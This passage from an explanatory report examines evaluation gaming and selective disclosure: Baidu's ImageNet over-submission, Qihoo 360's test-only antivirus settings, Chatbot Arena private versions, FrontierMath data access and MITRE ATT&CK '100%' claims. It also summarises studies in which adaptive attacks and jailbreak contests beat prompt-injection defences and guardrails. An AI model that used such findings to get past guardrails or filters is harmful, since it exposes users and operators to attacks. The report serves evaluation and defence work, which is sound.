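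The organisers explained that repeated testing could have let Baidu's team pick the luckiest of many similar versions and use the test scores to decide which research to pursue. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked it not to use the test server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper.

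Baidu then held an inquiry. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) quotes the company's conclusion that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the submission limit. Baidu dismissed the team leader, Ren Wu, who denied cheating. He argued that "you" in the rule meant each person and that a limit on teams would have said "your team". He reckoned that the team, with five authors, could have made about 260 submissions.

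The wording was ambiguous, but the team exceeded the limit even under Wu's reading. Five people would have been allowed ten submissions a week, far fewer than the 40 in March, and would not have needed 30 accounts. Wu admitted that the team had exceeded ten on two occasions.

It is harder to say how much the extra submissions helped. Baidu led Google by 0.24 percentage points, or about 240 images. On a test of this size, the luckiest of 200 unrelated submissions would beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points. Baidu's submissions were probably very similar to one another, which would make the gain from luck smaller. This kind of luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. But five months of research guided by test scores could have added to the lead, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Most of the improvement since Baidu's earlier announced error rate of 5.98% was probably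 real.

### Qihoo 360's antivirus settings

Baidu's excess submissions cast doubt on whether it would score as well on new images. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had a different problem, because the product that did well in tests was set up differently from the one on its customers' computers.

Qihoo's antivirus software contained several detection engines, including its own QVM and one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender. On 30 April 2015, three testing laboratories published a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. They had found that every product Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. The laboratories said those settings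 gave considerably less protection and made false alarms more likely.

Customers could change the settings, but most never do, so most laboratories test the defaults. The laboratories would not necessarily have avoided the problem by downloading the software from Qihoo's website, because they found the test settings even in versions on apparently public pages.

Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that Qihoo's submitted version had tied for first place in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 tests. One of the companies it tied with was Bitdefender, whose engine Qihoo was using.

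The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. They may have needed a tip to discover the difference. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) cites sources who said the investigation followed an anonymous article on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, which also made antivirus software.

Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said the licensed engine was off by default because most users had less powerful computers, and that anyone could switch it on. The company also argued that the tests reflected Western habits and treated some add-ons that were legitimate in China as malware. It said it would stop taking part in the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three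 antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

Some of this is reasonable, since a slower computer may well need a lighter engine and a test designed in Europe may suit Chinese users badly. But these are reasons to publish results for the default settings alongside the others. Qihoo's claim that it had declared the configuration is also hard to reconcile with the laboratories' account that it confirmed the difference only after several requests. Even if the laboratories had known all along, readers of the rankings would not have known about the difference.

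It is unclear how much protection customers lost in 2015. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists a product labelled "QVM" in December 2014 with a protection score of 5.5 out of 6, the same as another Qihoo product tested at the same time. That entry seems inconsistent with the statement that QVM was never on in the submitted products, and AV-TEST's list does not explain it. AV-TEST was testing Qihoo's products again by August 2015. In October 2017, it tested the same version of one product in two configurations, which gives a clearer comparison. The product scored 1 for protection with the default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and the German company Avira.

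Qihoo also accused Baidu and the Chinese technology company Tencent of submitting special versions. The laboratories found markers naming test laboratories in both companies' products, but accepted the companies' explanations and found no significant advantage. Within a week, however, they found that Tencent had optimised its products for speed tests in ways that could make them worse at detecting malware, according to Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that Virus Bulletin revoked Tencent's certifications for 2015 too.

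### Static tests and attackers who adapt

An AI defence can earn a misleading score even if nobody changes its settings or exceeds a submission limit. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Overfitting could explain part of this gap. Some of the defences had been trained on examples of known attacks, so they may have learned to stop little beyond those examples.

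Weak original testing could produce the same gap without any overfitting, because a defence can pass an easy test even if its developers did not design it for that test. Many developers had tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks. Others had used general-purpose attack software with small computing budgets and had not adapted it to the defence.

For at least two of the 12 defences, weak testing looks like the better explanation. Both change how the model's input is arranged and need no additional training. The researchers installed them on a public benchmark themselves, so probably no one had fitted them to its attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%.

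A fresh static test could help separate the two explanations. After the developer had finished the defence, testers would write new attacks of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, without adapting them to the defence. An overfitted defence should do worse on the new attacks than on the old ones, whereas one that had merely faced weak tests should do about equally well on both and fail only when attackers adapted to it.

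### Results on fresh test items

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar test of ten downloadable guardrails, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

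These accuracy figures count both blocking harmful prompts and letting harmless ones through. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through would therefore score much better on the public set, even if it had never seen any of its prompts. The last two columns below use his totals to estimate how many harmful prompts each guardrail caught. The estimates are ranges because he does not report results for the ten new harmless prompts separately.

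| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

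When only harmful prompts are counted, the 26-point drop in accuracy for Meta's guardrail almost disappears. The guardrail caught about a fifth of them in both sets, and its public score was higher mainly because it rarely blocked harmless prompts. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large.

Overfitting is a plausible reason, especially since Granite-Guardian caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard did. But the new prompts were also less openly harmful than the public ones, and Young expected them to be difficult when he wrote them. A guardrail that is good at spotting blatant requests would do worse on them even if its developer had never seen the public collections. Young acknowledges that he cannot prove the public prompts were in anyone's training data. The new set is also small, so its results have a margin of error of about eight points.

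Research from 2026 supports the same conclusion, but the effects are smaller or less direct. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a study by Fomin, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), that compared two ways of testing detectors. Developers usually train a detector on part of each public dataset and test it on the rest. In the stricter method, they leave one whole dataset out of training and test on that. The usual method inflated results by up to 8.4 points on AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Both methods use public data, so the difference reflects how unfamiliar the dataset was and can arise even if nobody wrote deliberately difficult prompts.

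*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) shows how a developer can check its own work. It tested a detector called prompt-shield on three outside benchmarks that were not used to design it. The benchmarks contained more than 8,000 attacks in total. The results suggested that matching known patterns catches only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect prompt injections.

An experiment in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) suggests why detectors may do badly on unfamiliar attacks. The detectors reacted more to harmful-sounding content than to the presence of an injected instruction. Such a detector could do well on a public test full of alarming language without having learned to recognise prompt injections.

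*Poly-Guard* (2025) found some evidence against overfitting. It tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, and those that did well in one area of social media tended to do well in neighbouring areas. It concluded that guardrails were "not merely overfitting to narrow categories". That conclusion is fair for categories, but a guardrail could do well in neighbouring categories and still fail on attacks written after the test.

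Buyers often cannot make even these comparisons. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that the published figures for two ready-made prompt-injection detectors come from private test sets that outsiders cannot check. The developers might have kept the test items out of development entirely, or they might have consulted them after every change. To rule out the second possibility, a developer would have to disclose when it finished the detector, when it collected the test items, and how many times it ran the test.

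## Selective disclosure of results

A developer that runs a test many times decides which runs to publish. Selective disclosure means publishing some results of a test and withholding others in a way that changes what readers conclude. It can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate.

Organisers often have good reasons to withhold material. Gray Swan and Lakera kept their strongest attacks private to prevent misuse, but readers still learned how often the attacks worked.

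A reader can tell harmless secrecy from misleading secrecy by asking whether the missing result would change the ranking or the claim. Suppose the maker of a homework helper hires testers, who get it to write an essay in 4% of attempts. The firm can publish that rate and keep the testers' messages secret without misleading anyone. But if it had hired three teams, with success rates of 4%, 9% and 11%, and published only the lowest, the missing results would change what a school concludes.

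### Forms of selective disclosure

The simplest method is to test several versions of a product in private and publish only the best score.

Organisers often enter unreleased models under code names, which also lets firms choose which public results are linked to them. If a firm reveals a model's name only when it scores well, its poor results stay in the table anonymously.

A firm can also withdraw before a bad result appears, or stay away altogether, as some security vendors have done with the public evaluations that the research organisation MITRE runs.

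Non-disclosure agreements prevent contestants who break the sponsor's product from saying so, which leaves the sponsor to decide whether anyone else finds out.

A firm can also publish only one of several measures. For example, a developer could accurately quote its 1.45% break rate from the 2025 agent contest but omit that attackers eventually produced every target behaviour, which its customers would want to know.

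### How much a firm gains by picking the best score

Suppose a firm tests k versions of a product that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. The firm publishes the highest score.

Let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is less than x standard deviations above zero. If the errors are independent, the chance that all k of them are below that level is Φ(x)^k. Setting this equal to one half gives the median of the top error. For k = 10, Φ(x) must be 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, so x is 1.50. For k = 27, Φ(x) must be 0.975, so x is 1.95. The average top error is slightly higher than the median, at about 1.5s for ten versions and 2.0s for 27, because the top error is occasionally very large.

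The last column of the table applies this to a guardrail that truly lets through 3% of attacks. The firm tests each version with 1,000 attacks, which makes s about 0.54 percentage points, and publishes the lowest rate.

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score | Published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.2% |
| 27 | 2.00s | 1.9% |
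| 50 | 2.25s | 1.8% |

With 27 versions, the firm can expect to cut its published rate by about a third without improving anything. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten versions.

Larger tests reduce the gain, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attacks. The firm can remove the gain by testing its chosen version again on new attacks and publishing only the second score, which will be right on average however many versions it tried first.

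### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models by general quality. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and each vote is called a "battle". The site calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a language model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Developers care a great deal about the resulting leaderboard.

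In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found ten from Google and 27 from Meta, with all of Meta's appearing in March, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

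A developer could test these versions, see the scores and publish only the model it preferred. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 scored, so the benefit to Meta is unknown. The version of Llama 4 that Meta put on the leaderboard caused a separate dispute. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference.

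Singh and colleagues tested the effect of multiple entries by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The confidence intervals for the identical copies extended about 21 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, the standard error of each score was about 11 points. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would then add about 17 points to the score on average, and picking the highest of 27 would add about 22. A model with a 17-point lead would win only about 52% of battles, but that lead can move it up several places in a crowded ranking.

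The paper's simulations gave larger gains, though it is inconsistent about their size. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, and another at about 50 points for 20.

#### The operators' reply

Arena replied that the simulations used an arbitrary amount of variation and were unrelated to its actual data. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise.

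Arena is right about the noise, but that noise is why vendors gain from picking their best score. Its estimate is also compatible with the calculation above. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies that s is about 5 points, which is plausible for scores based on more votes than the two copies received.

The more important disagreement is whether a higher score reflects a better model. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement and that helping developers find their best version is good. If the versions' true scores vary with standard deviation t, and measurement error has standard deviation s, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). On average, t²/(s² + t²) of the winner's lead over the average version is then real. If s and t are both 11 points, the best of ten versions will score about 24 points above average, and about 12 of those points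 will be due to luck.

Even the real part of a higher score may reflect only what Arena's voters like, and it favors developers with many versions to test. Singh and colleagues show that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can choose among several entries.

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems could handle. It also said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had tested private versions only to study the effect. Arena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 versions.

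#### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from the prompts that Arena's visitors write. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask for only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

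Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings its total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena data can help with later tests because visitors repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 prompts from the site. With 30% Arena data the rate was 42.7%, and with 70% it was 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the model had not improved at everything.

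Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and that the experiment therefore shows nothing about human votes. This does limit the finding, although ArenaHard scores closely track the human rankings. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with Arena-like prompts, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise a model's leaderboard rank.

#### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, allows developers to test several private versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force in late October, keeps these rules.

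Arena has tightened other rules. Once it starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test or the release of the score. A developer that publishes a score shortly before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also now lists every model it retires. Singh and colleagues had found that it had effectively stopped showing 205 models to voters, but that only 47 of them were on its official list.

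If a developer releases a model after testing it privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The advantage from lucky early votes disappears if Arena then counts only the new votes, but about half of it remains if Arena combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI and the makers of FrontierMath withheld a fact about the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had solved less than 2%.

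That same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that OpenAI had access to the problems. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Many people had assumed that no AI company could see the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch admitted that it could have told its contractors earlier that an AI company was paying.

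Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Other commenters pointed out that a company could also gain by using the problems to compare model versions during development. Epoch was still preparing the 50 held-out problems, so nobody had independently checked the 25% score. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

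The missing information would not have changed the score, but without it, readers thought a company had done well on a secret test when it had graded itself on problems it owned.

Epoch ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had used a prerelease version in December and that Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The lower score therefore does not prove that the earlier one was wrong, or that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

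Held-out problems have since provided a better check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest problems, 28 of which OpenAI had. Over two runs, the model solved three of those 28 (11%) and five of the 20 that Epoch had held out (25%). These numbers are very small, but leaked answers would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had.

Epoch has also changed what it discloses. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected or removed them in June 2026. In *Funders*, Epoch AI promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data access, and lists two projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The list gives amounts for most donations but not for commercial work,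 so readers cannot tell how much Epoch depends on the companies whose models it tests.

### Safety challenges

#### Models that keep their code names

On Gray Swan's leaderboard for the 2025 agent contest, seven of the 22 models have code names such as Spica and Orion. All seven rank between ninth and 18th. If the code names were assigned at random, the chance that none would be in the top eight is about 2%.

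It looks as if developers revealed only their good results, but there are innocent explanations. Several of the unnamed models could be similar versions from one developer, which would make a cluster much less surprising. Developers may also never have released these models, in which case customers do not need their names. The four worst models are listed under their real names, which does not fit the idea that developers were simply hiding failures.

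The unnamed models' scores are still in the table, so revealing the names would not change the ranking, but it could change how readers judge a developer's claims. If a developer advertised that its model came fourth, readers would want to know whether it had also entered the models in 12th and 17th place.

#### Who gets the attacks

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the partner laboratories and the two government institutes received far more attacks than the public did. Gray Swan published 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones. Dziemian and colleagues chose them because they did not work on any closed model. An outsider who replayed them against Claude and Gemini would therefore expect no successes, and could not tell from that result which model is more secure.

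There is a strong case for keeping the other attacks private. Gray Swan took the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each model. Publishing them would have put the customers of almost every vendor at risk.

Outsiders can check a success rate without seeing the text of the attacks. Gray Swan could publish a row for each attempt, giving the model, the scenario and each judge's verdict, much as Microsoft did for its commercial classifier. Readers could then recalculate the ranking under a different scoring rule or without the computer-screen tasks. They would still have to trust the verdicts, which the two government institutes can check.

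#### OpenAI's public challenge and its private bounties

OpenAI has used both open and confidential formats. In August 2025 it launched a $500,000 contest on Kaggle to find flaws in gpt-oss, two models with downloadable weights. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the outcome from a prizewinner's point of view. Contestants made more than 600 submissions and published write-ups, some with code, and 15 teams presented their work at a closing symposium.

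OpenAI asked entrants in its red-teaming challenge only for new kinds of flaws. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objected that outsiders could not tell which flaws OpenAI already knew about or whether it had fixed them. She wanted the company to report which findings led to changes. Public write-ups do not include that information, and a success rate cannot be calculated from a collection of new flaws.

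In September 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions on biological risks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same amount in April 2026, but for five questions. In both programmes, OpenAI selected the participants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, any findings and all communications.

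These terms barred participants from announcing a successful jailbreak or saying how long the model had withstood attacks. OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because nobody had succeeded or because somebody had. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 covered similarly dangerous subjects, but the company still reported the number of participants, chats and winners.

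The two formats suit different risks. The Kaggle contest concerned behaviour such as deception and cheating at tasks. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a published jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help. A working method for getting weapons advice from a widely used commercial model is much more dangerous. That danger justifies keeping the prompts secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the number of successful attempts.

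### When confidentiality is justified

The best argument for confidentiality, apart from the danger of publishing working attacks, is that firms may test more if they can fail in private. LMArena (now Arena) argued that testing unreleased models lets the public influence AI development. Singh and colleagues also accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. If Arena published every private score under the developer's name, developers might keep their weaker versions in-house, and the public would learn less.

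This is a good reason to let developers hide the names of versions they reject, but not the number. Without the number, readers may mistake the best of 27 scores for the result of a single attempt, and not know to discount it or wait for a fresh test.

Merely announcing that a break succeeded would rarely tell attackers much, since UK AISI already reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tests. A sponsor that still worries about encouraging attackers to look for the break can wait until it has repaired the product before announcing the result.

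Only someone who has seen the missing result can tell whether it would change the ranking or the claim, and that person often has a reason to say it would not. Organisers can avoid relying on that person's judgement by deciding what they will publish before anyone knows the scores. Arena does this for public models by refusing to stop a test once it has begun, and testers of security products have developed their own rules on withdrawal and publication. For a confidential bounty, OpenAI could promise in advance to publish the number of participants, attempts and successful jailbreaks after each round, without revealing any prompts.

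## Rankings in marketing

An advertised rank can mislead buyers even when the organiser publishes every result, because advertisements seldom have room for the conditions behind the rank. Suppose the maker of a homework helper advertises that it "ranked first" in a public safety challenge. The claim may be true, but a school will probably take it to mean that the product is the safest homework helper on sale and therefore safe for its pupils.

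### From first place to a safe purchase

Some product has to come first even if all are equally secure. Suppose the homework helper let through 20 of 1,000 attacks and the runner-up let through 26. If the two products were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The school needs the number of attacks as well as the ranks to conclude that the winner is safer.

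A buyer also needs to know whether contestants attacked the same version of the product that it would be buying. The vendor may have entered a version with stricter settings, or the organiser may have switched off filters that customers normally get.

Even a clear win in a challenge may involve a threat that isn't the buyer's main concern. This school mostly worries about pupils persuading the helper to write their essays, and the results of a prompt-injection contest are of little use in judging that risk.

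Results also go out of date, and an advertisement that cites them can stay on a website long after they do. A vendor may replace its model several times a year, and an attack that nobody knew in March may be common by June.

If the school can settle all these points, it can reasonably conclude that the winner is safer than the other entrants, but the winner may still be unsafe. In the 2025 agent contest, attackers eventually got all 44 kinds of misbehaviour out of the top-ranked model. Whether a product is safe enough depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they would do at that school, which a rank doesn't measure.

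### The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations

Makers of security software have advertised their test results in this way for years. The best-known of these tests is the ATT&CK Evaluations, run since 2019 by MITRE, an American non-profit that does some of its security work for the US government. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques real attackers use. The main annual round, Enterprise, tests products that monitor a company's computers for signs of a break-in.

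Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a round of tests, which vendors enter voluntarily. MITRE's staff choose real hacking groups, study public reports on how each one works, and recreate its methods in a complete attack on a mock company network. They also determine what a product should detect at each step.

MITRE's 2024 tests took several days per vendor, according to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* by Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm. MITRE first ran attacks to see what the vendor's product detected. The vendor then had a day to change the product's settings, for example by adding detection rules, and try again. The protection tests, which measured what the product blocked, came last.

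Vendors know in advance which groups MITRE will imitate, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test". But vendors do not know exactly which techniques MITRE will choose, as MITRE engineer Lex Crumpton explains in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

MITRE publishes the results but does not name a winner, leaving companies to decide which product suits their needs. Its announcement of the 2025 results repeats that the evaluations "do not rank vendors".

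#### Several kinds of 100%

Without an official score, each vendor can calculate its own. Techzine reports that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks was the only company to claim a "perfect score", but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. They counted every attack step their products recorded, including some that produced a log entry but no alert. SentinelOne claimed 100% detection and protection in the same round. The average detection score that year was 73%.

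CrowdStrike (2025) announced "100% detection and 100% protection with no false positives" in the 2025 round. Sophos also announced 100% detection and reported that it received the highest rating, for identifying the attacker's exact technique, on 25 of 28 sub-steps. Its score by that stricter measure was 89%.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike's product generated only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos's generated hundreds, though Sophos's console may hide many of the less serious ones. Sophos's product was also one of three that blocked harmless activity in a test of false alarms. CrowdStrike's did not, which supports its claim of no false positives. A buyer who saw only "100% detection" would have missed a large difference in how much work the two products create for a security team.

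The protection figure is based on only five attacks. MITRE planned seven tests, but dropped one because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration, and another measured only false alarms. Even if the five were a random sample of real attacks, a product that stopped all of them could still fail against up to 45% of such attacks, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Counting the steps within each attack would give a larger sample, but the steps are not independent.

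Forrester says a vendor claiming 100% is probably doing at least one of three things: showing only its favorable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating the test as a competition. Forrester also points out that some of the techniques in the test are often innocent. For example, many system administrators open a Unix shell, a program for typing commands, every day. A product that raised an alarm each time would score well but be exhausting to use.

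In 2024, MITRE tried to make its evaluation results harder to use in marketing by adding harmless background activity and counting alerts. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop, for its article *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates.

Vendors have since become a little more careful. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) found that they avoided declaring outright victory and advertised 100% in particular categories. Sophos tells readers on one page that there is "no single way to interpret the results" and that MITRE does not rank or rate anyone. When the security firm Field Effect (2026) announced its entry in the 2026 round, it warned that results from a controlled test may not carry over to every customer's systems.

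A company can also use the test's reputation without taking part. VectorCertain's press release *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (March 2026) claimed that the company's product had blocked every attack in 14,208 tests based on MITRE's 2025 scenarios. *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate* (2026), a Newsworthy staff news item, states that these tests were internal. It also gives 31% as the highest block rate among the official entrants, which cannot be the same measure as CrowdStrike's 100%. Because VectorCertain has no official score, readers can't easily judge its claim against CrowdStrike's.

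MITRE's refusal to rank vendors is understandable, since a bank and a small school need different things from a security product. But it leaves the vendors, who have the most to gain, to summarise the results. MITRE has also encouraged buyers to see participation itself as meaningful. In Trifiletti's article, MITRE vice president Wen Masters compares the evaluations to builders' certifications and calls them "a mark of readiness". Unlike those certifications, though, the evaluations have no pass mark.

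### Why vendors left in 2025

The Enterprise round had about 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The withdrawals of Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks drew most of the attention, but a comparison of the 2025 entrants with MITRE's 2024 list shows that 11 of the 19 did not return. Acronis, CrowdStrike and Cyberani joined the eight that did.

All three companies had taken part a year earlier, and they gave similar reasons for withdrawing. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and "on delivering product innovation to our customers". SentinelOne (2025) wanted to put its engineers on "customer-focused initiatives". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Palo Alto Networks wanted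 to speed up "critical platform innovations".

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that entering takes a lot of staff time. He told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE makes the test harder every year and may have made it too hard. He also said MITRE had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse.

Critics thought the test had become expensive publicity. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on good press instead of better security. Three months later, CrowdStrike announced its perfect scores. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck described the exercise as "a giant distraction to building better products". Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors used settings designed for MITRE's criteria, which would have given a real security team too many alerts to handle.

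The companies may also have stayed away because they expected to do badly. The 2025 round added attacks on cloud services, which were new to everyone, and a vendor that doesn't take part avoids the risk of a bad score. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, and the publicity and the cost could easily have been enough to deter them. Buyers lost a comparison with three of the largest suppliers. The remaining vendors' results also looked better than those from the previous round. Techzine reports that two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack activity in 2024, whereas the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Easier scenarios, better products and the departure of weak entrants could all have contributed.

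MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026. For that year's round, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" in *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026). A common score would make it much harder for four companies to claim 100% by different methods. The results had apparently not been released by early December.

Vendors meanwhile gained an alternative to MITRE's programme. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined PIVOT, a six-month test by the British company SE Labs, with results due in January 2027. SE Labs does not tell vendors when its attacks will occur. Palo Alto Networks left MITRE's programme but joined this one, which suggests that the effort of being tested was not its only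 reason for leaving, though its priorities may have changed in a year.

### What AI companies can fairly claim

The problems with MITRE's 100% scores also affect AI challenges. The company behind DKnownAI Guard could truthfully advertise that its guardrail came first on both measures in its own comparison, without telling buyers how narrow both leads were.

The organisers' paper on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would support an advertisement saying that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of 13 models in a three-week contest, with outside filters switched off. Calling the model "secure against prompt injection" would go beyond the paper's results, because attackers still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

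#### Reflection's report on Beam

A developer's technical report is partly a scientific document and partly an advertisement. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduced the company's first downloadable model in November, contains both careful and careless claims.

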